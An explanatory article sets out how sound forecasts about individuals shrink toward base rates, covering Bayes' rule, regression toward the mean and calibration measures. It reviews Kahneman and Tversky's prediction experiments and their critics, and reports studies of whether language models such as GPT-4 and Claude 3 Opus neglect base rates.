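# Do language models shrink forecasts about individuals toward base rates?

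## What a sound forecast about one person looks like

A forecast about an individual is an estimate of how one person will turn out, such as whether a released prisoner will offend again, what grades a student will earn, or how well an applicant will do a job. It is based partly on how other people in the same position turned out. The forecaster uses the base rate, which is the share of a stated group that has the outcome, or the group's average if the outcome is a number. The forecaster also uses cues, which are pieces of information about the person, such as an interview score, an essay or a prior arrest. Most cues about people are weak, and a sound forecast from a weak cue stays close to what is usual for the group. Statisticians use the term shrinkage for moving a forecast from what the cue alone suggests toward the group average, with a larger move for a weaker cue.

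People often shrink their forecasts about individuals too little toward base rates. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky documented this habit in experiments from the early 1970s, and their paper *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1972) sets out the statistical rules that their subjects broke. Language models now raise the same problem. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) gives the example of someone who shows a model a job applicant's CV and asks for the chance that the applicant will perform well. Some applicants with the same features will do well and others will not, so a good answer has to reflect that uncertainty. The amount of uncertainty is calculated in the same way whether the forecast comes from a psychologist, a parole board or a language model.

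### Yes-or-no outcomes

Suppose that 20% of the people in some group of released prisoners reoffend, and that a certain cue is twice as common among those who reoffend as among those who do not. The number two is the cue's likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule combines it with the base rate, and the rule is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not:

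odds after the cue = odds before the cue × likelihood ratio

The odds before the cue are 20 to 80, or 1/4. The cue doubles them to 1/2. A probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds, so the forecast is 1/2 divided by 3/2, which is 1/3, or about 33%.

Counting people gives the same answer. Suppose 20 of 100 released people reoffend, and the cue is present in 10 of those 20 and in 20 of the 80 who don't reoffend. The cue is then twice as common among those who reoffend (50% against 25%). Of the 30 people with the cue, 10 reoffend, as do 10 of the 70 without it. The right forecast is therefore about 33% for someone with the cue and about 14% for someone without it.

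A forecaster who ignores the base rate entirely in effect starts from even odds and arrives at 2 to 1, or 67%. That would be correct in a group where half the people reoffend, but in this group it is double the true figure. Base-rate neglect means giving the base rate less weight than Bayes' rule requires, and the 67% forecast is the extreme case.

However vivid a cue about a person is, the base rate still matters unless the cue is infallible. If the same description is applied to someone from a group with a 30% base rate and then to someone from a group with a 70% base rate, the odds in the second case must be (70/30) ÷ (30/70), or about 5.4 times, the odds in the first. Kahneman and Tversky point out that the description's likelihood ratio cancels in this comparison, so an experimenter can test whether judges use base rates without knowing how informative the description is. The base rate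 also matters when there are several cues. Their likelihood ratios can be multiplied only if each cue adds new information, and two cues that largely repeat each other, such as an interviewer's rating and the same interviewer's written comments, count for little more than one.

### Numerical outcomes

Job performance and grades are matters of degree, and for these the strength of a cue is its validity, the correlation *r* between the cue and the outcome it is used to predict. A validity of 0 means that the cue has no straight-line relation to the outcome, and a validity of 1 means that it fixes the outcome exactly. The forecasting rule is easiest to write in standard units, which count how many standard deviations a value lies above or below its average (the standard deviation being a typical distance from the average):

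forecast in standard units = *r* × cue in standard units

An applicant scores 2 standard deviations above average in an interview with a validity of 0.3. The forecast for performance is 0.3 × 2, or 0.6 standard deviations above average. If performance ratings average 70 points with a standard deviation of 10, the forecast is 76 points. A manager who predicts 90 because the interview was outstanding has made a non-regressive prediction, one further from the group average than the validity of the cue justifies. If both distributions are bell-shaped, the applicant interviewed better than about 98% of applicants, but the correct forecast is near the 73rd percentile of performance.

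The forecast of 76 is still very uncertain. The typical error of such forecasts is √(1 − *r*²) times the standard deviation of the outcome, or 0.95 standard deviations when *r* = 0.3. About a quarter of applicants who interview this well will perform below average on the job, and only about 7% will be as exceptional there as they were in the interview. In *Intuitive Prediction*, a report on correcting experts' forecasts, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) calculate that even a correlation of 0.40 narrows the range of likely outcomes by only 8%, which many of their students found hard to believe.

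The same report applies the rule to a case where nobody has computed a correlation. A publisher expects a new book to sell 12,000 copies, while books of its type sell 4,000 on average. The publisher estimates that they could tell which of two manuscripts will sell more 80% of the time. Doubling that share and subtracting one gives 0.6, a crude stand-in for *r*. The corrected forecast starts at the average and moves 0.6 of the way toward the publisher's number: 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800 copies. The answer depends on which books count as "of its type", and choosing this reference class is a separate difficulty.

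### Why forecasts should vary less than outcomes

A rule about whole sets of forecasts follows from the formula in one step. In standard units the cue has a standard deviation of 1. Multiplying every value by *r* multiplies the standard deviation by the size of *r*, so across many people

standard deviation of forecasts = |*r*| × standard deviation of outcomes

If performance ratings have a standard deviation of 10 points and correlate with interview scores at 0.3, forecasts made from the interviews should have a standard deviation of 3 points. For any straight-line forecast fitted by least squares, the standard deviation of the forecasts equals that of the outcomes times the absolute value of the correlation, whatever the shape of the scatter. *Numerical Diagnostics*, a section of the online statistics textbook Inferential Thinking, illustrates this with the heights of parents and their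 grown children, which correlate at 0.32. The forecasts from parents' heights run from about 64 to 71 inches, while the children's actual heights run from about 55 to 80.

This also holds for the released prisoners. Their forecasts of 33% and 14% have a standard deviation of 8.7 percentage points across the 100 people, while the outcomes, coded as 0 or 1, have a standard deviation of 40 points. The ratio is 0.22, which is also the correlation between having the cue and reoffending. Bayes' rule and the regression formula are equivalent in this simple case. Everyone should get the same forecast if the cue has zero validity, and forecasts should vary as much as outcomes only if the cue is perfect.

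The shortfall has two sources. An interview score is partly noise, because the questions may have suited one applicant and another may have slept badly. And what the interview does measure reliably, such as fluency, is only partly what the job requires. Kahneman and Tversky stress that the source makes no difference to the forecast. An interview would have a validity of 0.3 if it measured exactly the right quality, but so noisily that the quality accounted for just 9% of the variance in scores. An error-free measurement of a trait that correlates at 0.3 with performance would have the same validity. In both cases, the applicant at 2 gets a forecast of 0.6.

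Kahneman and Tversky describe regression toward the mean as "a mathematical consequence of the presence of uncertainty". No force pulls people toward the average. If a class of students guesses at random on a test of 100 true-or-false questions, a few will score above 60, but the best forecast for their next score is 50, because they are no more likely than anyone else to be lucky again. Real test scores depend on both knowledge and luck, and the top scorers had, on average, more than their share of luck. Regression also works backwards in time, which a causal force could not do. Employees who are 2 standard deviations above average on the job had, on average, interview scores only 0.6 standard deviations above average. The group does not grow more alike either. As many students may get extreme scores on a second test as on the first, but they will not all be the same students.

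When the cue is weak, forecasts of this kind never single out the exceptional person, and an expert may object to that. But a manager who forecasts 2 standard deviations above average for every applicant with a top interview will spot the 7% or so who get there and overrate the other 93%. *Intuitive Prediction* argues that a fallible forecaster can catch a few exceptional cases only by wrongly labelling many others, and that in most situations this is a bad trade. The trade may be a good one where a single star makes up for a great many disappointments, but then the payoffs are the reason to hire, and the forecast should not change.

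### How to score a set of forecasts

If a forecast gives someone a 33% chance of reoffending, that person's outcome cannot show the forecast was wrong, because either outcome is possible at 33%. All the usual measures therefore need many forecasts and their outcomes.

Forecasts are calibrated when stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 30% of the people given a 30% chance have the outcome. Expected calibration error measures how far forecasts depart from this. The analyst sorts the forecasts into bins, commonly ten of equal width, finds the gap between the average forecast and the observed frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of people in the bin. If 100 people receive 80% and 50 of them have the outcome, while another 100 receive 20% and 20 of them do, the gaps are 30 and 0 percentage points, and the error is 0.15.

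That figure can be the same for forecasts that are too extreme and forecasts that are too timid, so it can't show whether a forecaster shrinks too much or too little. The calibration slope, which the analyst gets by regressing outcomes on forecasts, distinguishes the two. Its ideal value is 1. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, explain that a slope below 1 suggests forecasts that are too extreme and a slope above 1 suggests forecasts that are too moderate. The manager who makes performance forecasts as extreme as the interview scores has a slope of 0.3, and multiplying each forecast's distance from the average by 0.3 would correct this. For a yes-or-no outcome, the usual method, which *Risk prediction models for selection of lung cancer screening candidates* describes, is a logistic regression with the logarithm of the forecast odds as the only predictor. A slope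 of 0.5 with no constant term then means that forecasts of 90% and 10% should have been 75% and 25%. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of a model for coronary artery disease that had a slope of 0.63 when applied to 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. Its risk estimates were also too high overall.

Discrimination is how well forecasts rank people who have the outcome above those who do not. The usual measure is AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen person with the outcome has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen person without it. An AUC of 0.75 means that the ranking is right for three in four such pairs, and guessing gives 0.5. AUC depends only on the order of the forecasts, not their level. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, note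 that dividing every woman's estimated risk of ovarian cancer by 100 would leave the AUC of their example unchanged, although no patient would then appear to need advanced surgery. In a case from practice in the 2019 paper, two British models of heart-disease risk had nearly equal AUCs, 0.771 and 0.776, yet at the customary 20% threshold the first marked 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment and the second, which overestimated risk, marked 206.

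The Brier score measures both calibration and discrimination. It is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, coded 0 or 1, so lower is better. For a forecast of 33%, the squared gap is 0.45 if the person reoffends and 0.11 if they do not. The true probabilities give the lowest expected score, so a forecaster gains nothing by exaggerating.

The table compares five ways of forecasting for the 100 released prisoners and shows how the measures give different results. "Cue overweighted" means treating the likelihood ratio of 2 as if it were 4, with a matching exaggeration for people who lack the cue.

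| Way of forecasting | With cue (30 people) | Without cue (70 people) | Expected calibration error | Calibration slope | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 33% | 14% | 0 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.152 |
| Base rate for everyone | 20% | 20% | 0 | undefined | 0.50 | 0.160 |
| Cue overweighted | 50% | 10% | 0.08 | 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.162 |
| Base rate ignored | 67% | 40% | 0.28 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.232 |
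| 50% for everyone | 50% | 50% | 0.30 | undefined | 0.50 | 0.250 |

A forecaster who gives everyone the base rate is perfectly calibrated "by definition", as Cruz and colleagues remark. If 20% of a group reoffend and everyone in it is given a 20% chance, the forecasts match the outcome rate. But they don't distinguish between individuals, so their AUC is 0.5, the same as a coin toss. Good calibration alone therefore doesn't show that a forecaster has used the evidence about a person well, or at all.

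Overweighting the cue gives a slightly worse Brier score than ignoring it entirely, even though the cue is informative. The slope of 0.5 reveals the overweighting. Ignoring the base rate completely leaves the slope at 1, because it shifts the log odds of every forecast by the same amount. Someone who checks only the slope would therefore miss this error, but it shows up in the average forecast, which is 48% in a group where 20% reoffend.

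### Shrinkage is not hedging toward 50%

The last row of the table exaggerates a common habit of giving middling probabilities whatever the base rate. A forecast of 40% or 50% sounds cautious because it is far from both 0% and 100%. When about half the group has the outcome, hedging toward 50% and shrinking toward the base rate move forecasts in the same direction, so a test on such an outcome cannot distinguish them.

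Shrinking toward the base rate and hedging toward 50% give different forecasts when the outcome is rare. If 5% of the students at a college drop out in their first year, and a cue about one student has a likelihood ratio of 2, the odds that the student drops out rise from 1/19 to 2/19, which gives a forecast of 9.5%. A forecast of 40% would require a cue nearly 13 times as common among students who drop out as among those who stay, and a forecast of 50% would require one 19 times as common. The hedged forecast is therefore a large, unsupported claim about the student, roughly the one a reckless judge would make. Across the whole college, forecasting 50% for everyone yields a Brier score of 0.25, while forecasting 5% for everyone yields 0.0475.

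For the same reason, forecasts need the right spread and must also be centred on the base rate. Forecasts that all fall between 40% and 60% vary little, as forecasts from a weak cue should, but at this college they would be wrong about nearly every student.

### Getting a probability out of a language model

A language model computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. One way to get a forecast is to read those probabilities directly. Cruz and colleagues described a person from the US census, asked whether the person's income was above $50,000, and offered two answers labelled A and B. If the model gave the token "A" a probability of 0.45 and "B" 0.15, with the rest spread over other tokens, the forecast for A would be 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.15), or 75%. Since models tend to favour an option because of its position, the researchers also swapped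 the order of the answers and averaged the results.

Another method asks the model to write a probability. Researchers can also ask the same question many times, with some randomness in the model's choice of words, and count how often each answer appears. Counting works better for questions with a known answer than for forecasts. If a person has a 20% chance of reoffending, the best single answer to "Will this person reoffend?" is no, so a model that always gives the best answer would appear to put the chance at zero. Averaging several written probabilities avoids this problem.

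The methods can disagree about the same case, and each depends on the wording around it. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) held fixed the answers of five open models to four sets of factual questions and changed only the text before each answer when measuring its token probability. The average probability was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The AUC for ranking right answers above wrong ones also rose, from 0.57 to 0.76. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, the change of context reversed whether token probabilities or written ones were better calibrated. These were probabilities of being right about a fact, not forecasts about people, but the token probability of a forecast would also depend on both the model and the prompt.

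Forecasts also depend on whether a model has only learned to continue text (a base model) or has been further trained to follow requests (an instruction-tuned model). Among the 17 models that Cruz and colleagues tested, the base models' token probabilities clustered around 0.5, which is hedging, while those of instruction-tuned models were often near 0 or 1, however uncertain the outcome was. When asked for a written number instead, most instruction-tuned models were better calibrated, though their AUC fell slightly. Work on factual questions tends to point the other way. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites a review by Steyvers and Peters that found written confidence less reliable than token probabilities and more prone to overconfidence. The two results may not conflict, because doubt about one's own knowledge of a fact differs from doubt about how a stranger's life will go, and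 a model could express one well and the other badly.

Token probabilities are harder to use with reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) observes that the probability of the first token does not measure the answer such a model eventually gives. The probability of the answer itself is also a problem because, in the formula given in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025), it is conditional on the reasoning that came before. Once a model has written three paragraphs concluding that a prisoner will reoffend, a high probability for "yes" mostly reflects consistency with those paragraphs.

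That leaves the number the model writes, which tends toward certain values. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) cites earlier findings that written confidence falls mostly between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of 5, and that eight reasoning models leaned toward the ends of the scale on everyday questions where people gave graded answers. When Jhang asked models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, for five weighted estimates instead of one, answers at the ends of the scale became rarer in all 15 configurations, by between 6.5 and 39 percentage points. The questions had no known correct probability, so the experiment cannot show whether the less extreme numbers were more accurate.

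## How people misjudge individuals, and what critics of the experiments say

Kahneman and Tversky published their classic experiments on prediction in *Psychological Review* in 1973. Tests of language models reuse some of the designs, so they share some of the weaknesses that critics found.

### Tom W.

One experiment used a sketch of a student called Tom W., supposedly written by a psychologist during Tom's last year of high school. It described him as intelligent but not creative, orderly, fond of corny puns and science fiction, and not much interested in other people. One group of 69 people, who hadn't seen the sketch, estimated what share of first-year graduate students in the United States were in each of nine fields. Another 65 people read it and ranked the fields by how closely Tom resembled the typical student in each. A third group, 114 graduate students in psychology, ranked the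 fields by how likely Tom was to be studying them. Their ranking correlated at 0.97 with the resemblance ranking and at −0.65 with the estimated field sizes.

More than 95% of the psychology students thought Tom was more likely to be in computer science than in humanities and education. The first group had estimated that 7% of students were in computer science and 20% in humanities and education, so humanities and education was nearly three times as likely before anyone read the sketch. To reverse those odds, the sketch had to fit computer science students about three times as often as humanities and education students.

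An accurate and distinctive sketch could do that, but the psychology students did not think they had one. The sketch was based on projective tests, and their median guess was that predictions of a student's field from such tests would be right 23% of the time. Someone who answered "humanities and education" for every student would have been right about 20% of the time. By the students' own estimate, the sketch added very little accuracy, so their rankings should have stayed close to the sizes of the fields.

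In a follow-up with five other sketches, Kahneman and Tversky told 55 people that predictions from such descriptions were right about 55% of the time, and told another 50 people that the figure was 27%. The second group was less confident, giving its first choices an average 56% chance of being right, compared with 70% in the first group. But its rankings were hardly any closer to the base rates (an average correlation of 0.16, compared with 0.13). The same people also ranked the fields for "Don", about whom they knew only that he was a graduate student. Those rankings followed the base rates, with a correlation of 0.74, so people knew the base rates but stopped using them once they had a description.

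### Lawyers and engineers

In the best-known experiment, 171 people read five short descriptions of men, which they were told had been drawn at random from a set of 100 descriptions of engineers and lawyers. Of these people, 85 were told that the set contained 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and the other 86 were told that it contained 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. One of the men was Jack, a conservative and careful father of four who liked carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles.

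With these base rates, the odds that Jack is an engineer should be 5.4 times as high in the second group. If people in the first group put the chance at 50%, people in the second should put it at about 84%. Across the five descriptions, the two groups' answers averaged 50% and 55%. The difference was statistically significant, so people did not ignore the base rate completely, but for every description the groups' median answers were closer to being equal than to differing by the correct amount.

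Kahneman and Tversky wrote one description to fit engineers and lawyers equally well. It said that Dick was 30, married, able, motivated and well liked. The right probability that he was an engineer was therefore the base rate, which was 30% in one group and 70% in the other. Those were the median answers when people had no description, but for Dick the median was 50% in both groups. Some people may have meant "I can't tell" by 50%, but they knew the base rate and stopped using it once they read an uninformative description.

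### Grades, and the spread of predictions

Another study tested whether people make less extreme predictions from less informative cues. Three groups saw the same ten percentile scores and predicted each student's grade point average. The first group was told that the scores were class ranks in grades, so it only had to convert one scale into another. The second was told that they came from a test of mental concentration, on which a person's result could change a good deal with mood and sleep. The third was told that they measured sense of humour, which the instructions described as only loosely related to grades.

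| What the scores measured | People | Average predicted grade | Standard deviation of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grades themselves | 32 | 2.27 | 0.91 |
| Mental concentration | 37 | 2.35 | 0.87 |
| Sense of humour | 35 | 2.46 | 0.69 |

If the concentration test correlated with grades at 0.5, the standard deviation of that group's predictions should have been about 0.46, half that of the first group, which was only converting. It was 0.87, not significantly different from the first group's. People made less extreme predictions from sense of humour, but only by as much as a correlation of about 0.70 would justify. The instructions gave no correlation, so the exact size of the error is unknown. The average prediction also rose as the cue became less informative, which Kahneman and Tversky attribute to leniency.

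Professionals made the same mistake about real people. Officers who selected candidates for the Israeli army's officer school predicted the final grades of more than 200 successful candidates. They knew from research that their predictions had a validity of only 0.20 to 0.40, so the predicted grades should have varied only 20% to 40% as much as the real ones. Instead, the two distributions were almost identical, except that the officers predicted too few failures.

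### Resemblance and confidence

Kahneman and Tversky's explanation was that people judge by representativeness, or how closely a person resembles a stereotype. *Judgment under Uncertainty*, edited by Kahneman, Slovic and Tversky, illustrates this with Steve, who might be a librarian or a farmer. The number of librarians doesn't affect how much Steve resembles one, so anyone who judges by resemblance will ignore it. The reliability of the evidence doesn't affect resemblance either. A score at the 90th percentile on a concentration test seems to match grades at the 90th percentile, even if the student would score quite differently next week.

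Resemblance also affects confidence. People feel sure of a prediction when the evidence fits it well, and especially when all the evidence points the same way, and Kahneman and Tversky call the resulting unwarranted confidence the illusion of validity. In one experiment people predicted grades from two pairs of aptitude tests. They learned that all four tests predicted grades equally well, but that the tests in one pair were highly correlated with each other and those in the other pair were not. They were more confident when using the correlated pair, though it was the worse guide. If each test has a validity of *r* and the two tests correlate at *c*, the best combination of them has a validity of

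*r* × √(2 ÷ (1 + *c*))

If two tests each correlate at 0.4 with an outcome, their combined correlation with it is 0.57 when the tests are uncorrelated with each other, but only 0.42 when they correlate at 0.8. Similarly, an application whose parts all agree is more convincing than it should be, because much of it is repetition.

Training in statistics did not prevent such errors. Kahneman and Tversky told 108 psychology graduate students that a randomly chosen person had scored 140 on an IQ test that contained some random error, and asked for a range that probably included the person's true IQ. Because of regression toward the mean, the range should have been centred below 140, but only 24 students centred it there, while 73 centred it on 140.

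### Whether the problem has a right answer

Critics often object that nobody knows the likelihood ratio of a description like Jack's. Someone who believes men like him are 20 times as common among engineers as among lawyers is entitled to answer 90%, even if only 30 of the 100 are engineers. Ferreira, Assunção and Seruti (2023), in *When Cognitive Reflection Leads to Less Overall but More Systematic Judgment Bias*, conclude that the lawyer-engineer problem has no Bayesian solution. This is right about any single answer, but the comparison between the two groups does not depend on the likelihood ratio if both interpret the description in the same way.

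Ferreira and colleagues also found a way to score individual answers. They asked 80 students in Lisbon what percentage of engineers, and what percentage of lawyers, enjoyed reading science fiction and writing code. Answers of 90% and 30%, for example, gave a likelihood ratio of 3. The researchers then chose base rates for each student so that Bayes' rule, applied to the student's own numbers, gave a 25%, 50% or 75% chance that a person with those interests was an engineer. For a student with a ratio of 3, the correct answer would be 25% if the group had 10 engineers and 90 lawyers.

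The median answers were 25%, 50% and 60%, far better than the 1973 results would suggest. Individual answers still missed by 20 percentage points on average, and the mean answers were 33%, 47% and 56%. Ferreira and colleagues attribute the remaining error to underweighted base rates, although a tendency to answer near the middle of the scale could produce the same pattern. The procedure was also unusually helpful, because the base rate changed from problem to problem, which draws attention to it. Each problem also reminded the students of the two percentages they had just given, a reminder that a recruiter reading a CV doesn't get.

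### Whether people believe the random draw

The base rate of 30 engineers in 100 applies to Jack only if his description was drawn at random from the set. Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988), in *Presentation and Content*, point out that participants had only the experimenters' word for this, and that the descriptions were in fact written to match stereotypes. People seldom meet random samples in ordinary life. For example, the share of each profession in the whole country is a poor starting point for guessing the profession of a guest at a dean's birthday party.

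Gigerenzer and colleagues repeated the experiment with 97 students in Germany. About half only read that the draw was random. The others watched ten slips of paper go into an urn, three or seven of them marked as engineers, and drew one themselves. All ten slips in an urn secretly carried the same description, so that everyone judged the same people. Changing the base rate from 30% to 70% raised the average answer by 9.8 percentage points among those who read about the draw and by 17.3 points among those who made it. The average distance from the Bayesian answer was 18.4 points in the first group and 10.1 in the second. For Dick, changing the base rate made a difference of 1 point in the first group and 18 in the second, when the correct difference was 40. Doubt or inattention about the sampling therefore explains much of the neglect, but a good part of it remains when people draw the slip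 themselves.

Caricatures make a poor test of whether people use base rates. If a description fits 95% of engineers and 3% of lawyers, the probability that the person is an engineer is 93% when engineers make up 30% of the group and 99% when they make up 70%, so even a perfect reasoner would hardly seem to use the base rate. If the description fits 70% of engineers and 40% of lawyers, the right answers are 43% and 80%. Overly stereotyped descriptions may explain some of the tiny effect that base rates had in the 1973 experiment, but they can't explain the answers about Dick.

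Base-rate neglect disappeared when the subject was familiar. Students learned how many of 34 matches a football team had won in a season and the half-time score of one match, then estimated the chance that the team had won that match. Their median answers closely matched Bayes' rule with a likelihood ratio of 2 for a one-goal lead. In a real Bundesliga season, the ratio was about 3. The students combined the two pieces of information well but underestimated how informative the half-time score was.

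A parole board has less excuse for setting aside a base rate than a guest at the dean's party does. Its cases do come from the population that the base rate describes, prisoners who are up for release.

### How common the neglect is

Koehler (1996), in *The base rate fallacy reconsidered*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that psychologists had overstated the fallacy. People almost always give base rates some weight, and they give more when they have learned the rates from experience, when the problem is stated in frequencies, and when the base rate is reliable and more informative than the facts about the individual. They may also use a base rate where they should not, as Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji (2017) argue. Koehler also objects to the standard used to judge answers correct, because real base rates are often ambiguous or unstable, and a person can safely ignore one if the other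 evidence already contains the same information.

*Throwing out the baby with the bathwater* (1996), a reply published alongside the review, accepts much of this but defends both laboratory experiments and the Bayesian standard. Koehler's conclusion also allows for large errors, since a judge can use the base rate but give it far too little weight, as the 5-point difference in the lawyer-engineer experiment shows. The Israeli officers, moreover, were experienced, judged real candidates, and knew how weak their predictions were.

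Group averages can also mislead. In *On the generality and cognitive basis of base-rate neglect*, Stengard, Juslin and colleagues (2022) note that most evidence of neglect comes from problems with a very low base rate and a very accurate test, such as screening for a rare disease. They tested a wider range of problems and analysed each participant separately. Neglect appeared across the range, but people fell into two clusters, one ignoring the base rate almost entirely and the other taking almost full account of it. An average showing that people give base rates half the proper weight might therefore describe hardly anyone. The first group seemed to add up the pieces of information with fixed weights, and the second seemed to follow Bayes' rule.

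The proportions in such a split depend on the task. In *Base rate neglect and conservatism in probabilistic reasoning*, Howe, Perfors and colleagues (2022) had 107 people draw a chart of how many chips in a bag were likely to be red, then showed them five chips and asked for a new chart. Most people almost entirely disregarded the expectations in their first chart. When further experiments told people the starting distribution, they neglected it less. Many people also changed their estimates less in response to the chips than Bayes' rule requires. The two errors had no clear relation, so the same person can give too little weight to both the base rate and the evidence.

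### Too much from weak evidence

Whether people make too much or too little of evidence depends partly on how strong it is. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2024), 500 people saw one card from one of two decks and estimated which deck it came from. One deck had more spades and the other more diamonds, and the researchers varied how lopsided the decks were. Earlier experiments of this kind had almost always found that people updated too little, but when they showed a single card or chip, it pointed to the correct source at least 60% of the time (a likelihood ratio of 1.5 or more). With weaker signals, Augenblick and colleagues found that people updated too much, and treated very weak signals as if they were twice as strong as they were.

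Their explanation is that people usually know which way a piece of evidence points but have only a rough idea of how far it should move them, so they fall back on a typical amount. If *S* is the true strength of a signal, measured as the size of the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, the model gives

average perceived strength = *k* × *S*^β, with β between 0 and 1

Because β is below 1, perceived strength rises more slowly than true strength. It is too high for weak signals and too low for strong ones, and the two are equal when *S* equals *k*^(1/(1−β)). The same pattern appeared among 500 basketball fans, who overreacted to a basket in the first quarter and underreacted to one in the fourth. It also appeared in the prices of sports bets and stock options. The pattern remained in a version of the card experiment with unequal base rates, although people also showed modest base-rate neglect.

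Most files about people contain weak evidence, and small exaggerations of it add up. Suppose a prisoner comes from a group in which 20% reoffend, and the file contains four independent details, each 1.2 times as common among those who reoffend. Bayes' rule gives a forecast of 34%. A reader who treated each detail as twice as strong, which means squaring its likelihood ratio, would arrive at 52% despite using the base rate correctly. A reader who also neglected the base rate would give an even higher forecast.

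The card experiments do not settle where people switch between overreacting and underreacting to evidence about a person. People underreacted to cards with a likelihood ratio of 2, which is weak evidence by most standards. The theory also assumes that people know which way the evidence points, and they could not know that about Dick. In *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, Fan, Liang and Peng (2022) found that the error also depends on the question. Given the same information, people underreacted when they inferred the underlying state but overreacted when they forecast a future outcome. Recruiters and parole boards mostly forecast outcomes.

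## Whether models neglect base rates in word problems and updating tests

Researchers test language models on base rates in two main ways. One is to give a model a short written problem, often one of Kahneman and Tversky's, and check its answer against Bayes' rule. The other is to measure how much a model's probabilities change when new evidence arrives, and compare this with the change Bayes' rule requires. The results seem to conflict. In several word problems, models gave too much weight to a description and too little to the base rate, while in one large updating test every model changed its probabilities too little.

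### The classic problems

Early models did poorly. Suri and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-3.5 showed several familiar human biases, including judgment by representativeness, as Bessis, Wills and colleagues recount in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (2026). *Will the Real Linda Please Stand up...to Large Language Models?* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) introduced ReHeAT, a set of 202 questions on representativeness, some of which concern base rates or regression toward the mean. The team took 49 questions from the psychological literature and adapted the other 153. GPT-3.5 answered 35% correctly, GPT-4 31%, Llama 2 27% and PaLM 2 15%. Most of the models did worse on questions about combined categories, such as whether someone is more likely to be a bank teller or a feminist bank teller, than on base-rate questions. All four answered correctly when asked about the statistical principles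 without a story.

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, put sixteen questions to twelve models released between 2022 and 2024:

- GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o
- Claude 2, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Opus
- Gemini 1.0 Pro, 1.5 Flash and 1.5 Pro
- Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B

Each model answered 16 questions 100 times each, six about preferences and ten about beliefs. On the belief questions, newer and larger models did much better. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to eight each, Llama 3 70B and the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash to five each, and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro to two.

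Only one of the ten belief questions is about base rates, and none is about regression toward the mean. Three are about sample size, and the rest cover the conjunction fallacy, the gambler's fallacy, confirmation bias, anchoring and two kinds of overconfidence. A high total score is therefore weak evidence that a model uses base rates.

The base-rate question is about whether Jack, who likes carpentry and mathematical puzzles, is an engineer or a lawyer. GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B gave the rational answer every time, while Claude 3 Opus never did. Ten of Claude's 100 answers resembled the usual human error, and the other 90 were not human-like.

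Even a perfect score on the Jack problem is hard to interpret. Answers of 70% and 30% satisfy Bayes' rule because their odds differ by the required factor of 5.4, but a model could produce them by copying the base rates from the question and ignoring everything about Jack.

A separate forecasting task in the same study comes closer to testing regression to the mean. The models saw a chart of 40 values from a random series and forecast what came next. Each value equalled the previous one multiplied by a constant, ρ, plus noise, so the best forecast was ρ times the current value. The same rule applies to predicting job performance from an interview, with the interview's validity in place of ρ. Bini and colleagues varied ρ from 0 to 1 and worked out what ρ each model's forecasts implied.

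The implied ρ was close to the true one for GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro. It was too high for GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which the study classes as smaller models, so their forecasts moved too little toward the average. This error was largest when the true ρ was low, which is when the current value is least informative. The larger models' forecasts also stayed too close to the current value when they forecast five steps ahead. If ρ is 0.6, for example, only about 8% of the current value's distance from the average should remain after five steps. Telling them that the series followed an equation of this form made their one-step forecasts worse.

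### When a description fits a stereotype

In *Dual Traits in Probabilistic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Li and Rui (2024) ran three experiments that provided progressively less of the information Bayes' rule needs. When the question contained all the numbers, the best of the 15 models they tested outperformed people. The weaker models often failed because they made arithmetic mistakes, misread the question or lacked knowledge, so a wrong answer to a word problem doesn't prove base-rate neglect.

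In another experiment, the question gave the base rate but not the likelihood ratio. Psychologists had supposedly written descriptions of 100 professors, and the model read one about a professor called Jason. Either 75 of the professors were in computer science and 25 in the humanities, or the reverse. Raising the base rate for computer science from 25% to 75% should multiply the odds that Jason is a computer scientist by nine, whatever the description contains. The table gives the average probability of computer science for a neutral description and for one written to fit a computer scientist.

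| Respondent | Neutral description: base rate 75% / 25% | Computer-science description: base rate 75% / 25% | Ratio of odds for the computer-science description (should be 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75% / 25% | 78% / 74% | 1.25 |
| GPT-4 | 75% / 25% | 82% / 79% | 1.18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 75% / 25% | 76% / 65% | 1.68 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 71% / 27% | 89% / 76% | 2.58 |
| Mistral Large | 75% / 50% | 84% / 77% | 1.62 |
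| Llama 3 70B | 75% / 25% | 88% / 83% | 1.52 |
| People (base rates 70% / 30%) | 63% / 43% | 81% / 67% | 2.02 (should be 5.4) |

The figures for people come from the 1973 lawyer-engineer experiment and its replications, so the comparison is only rough.

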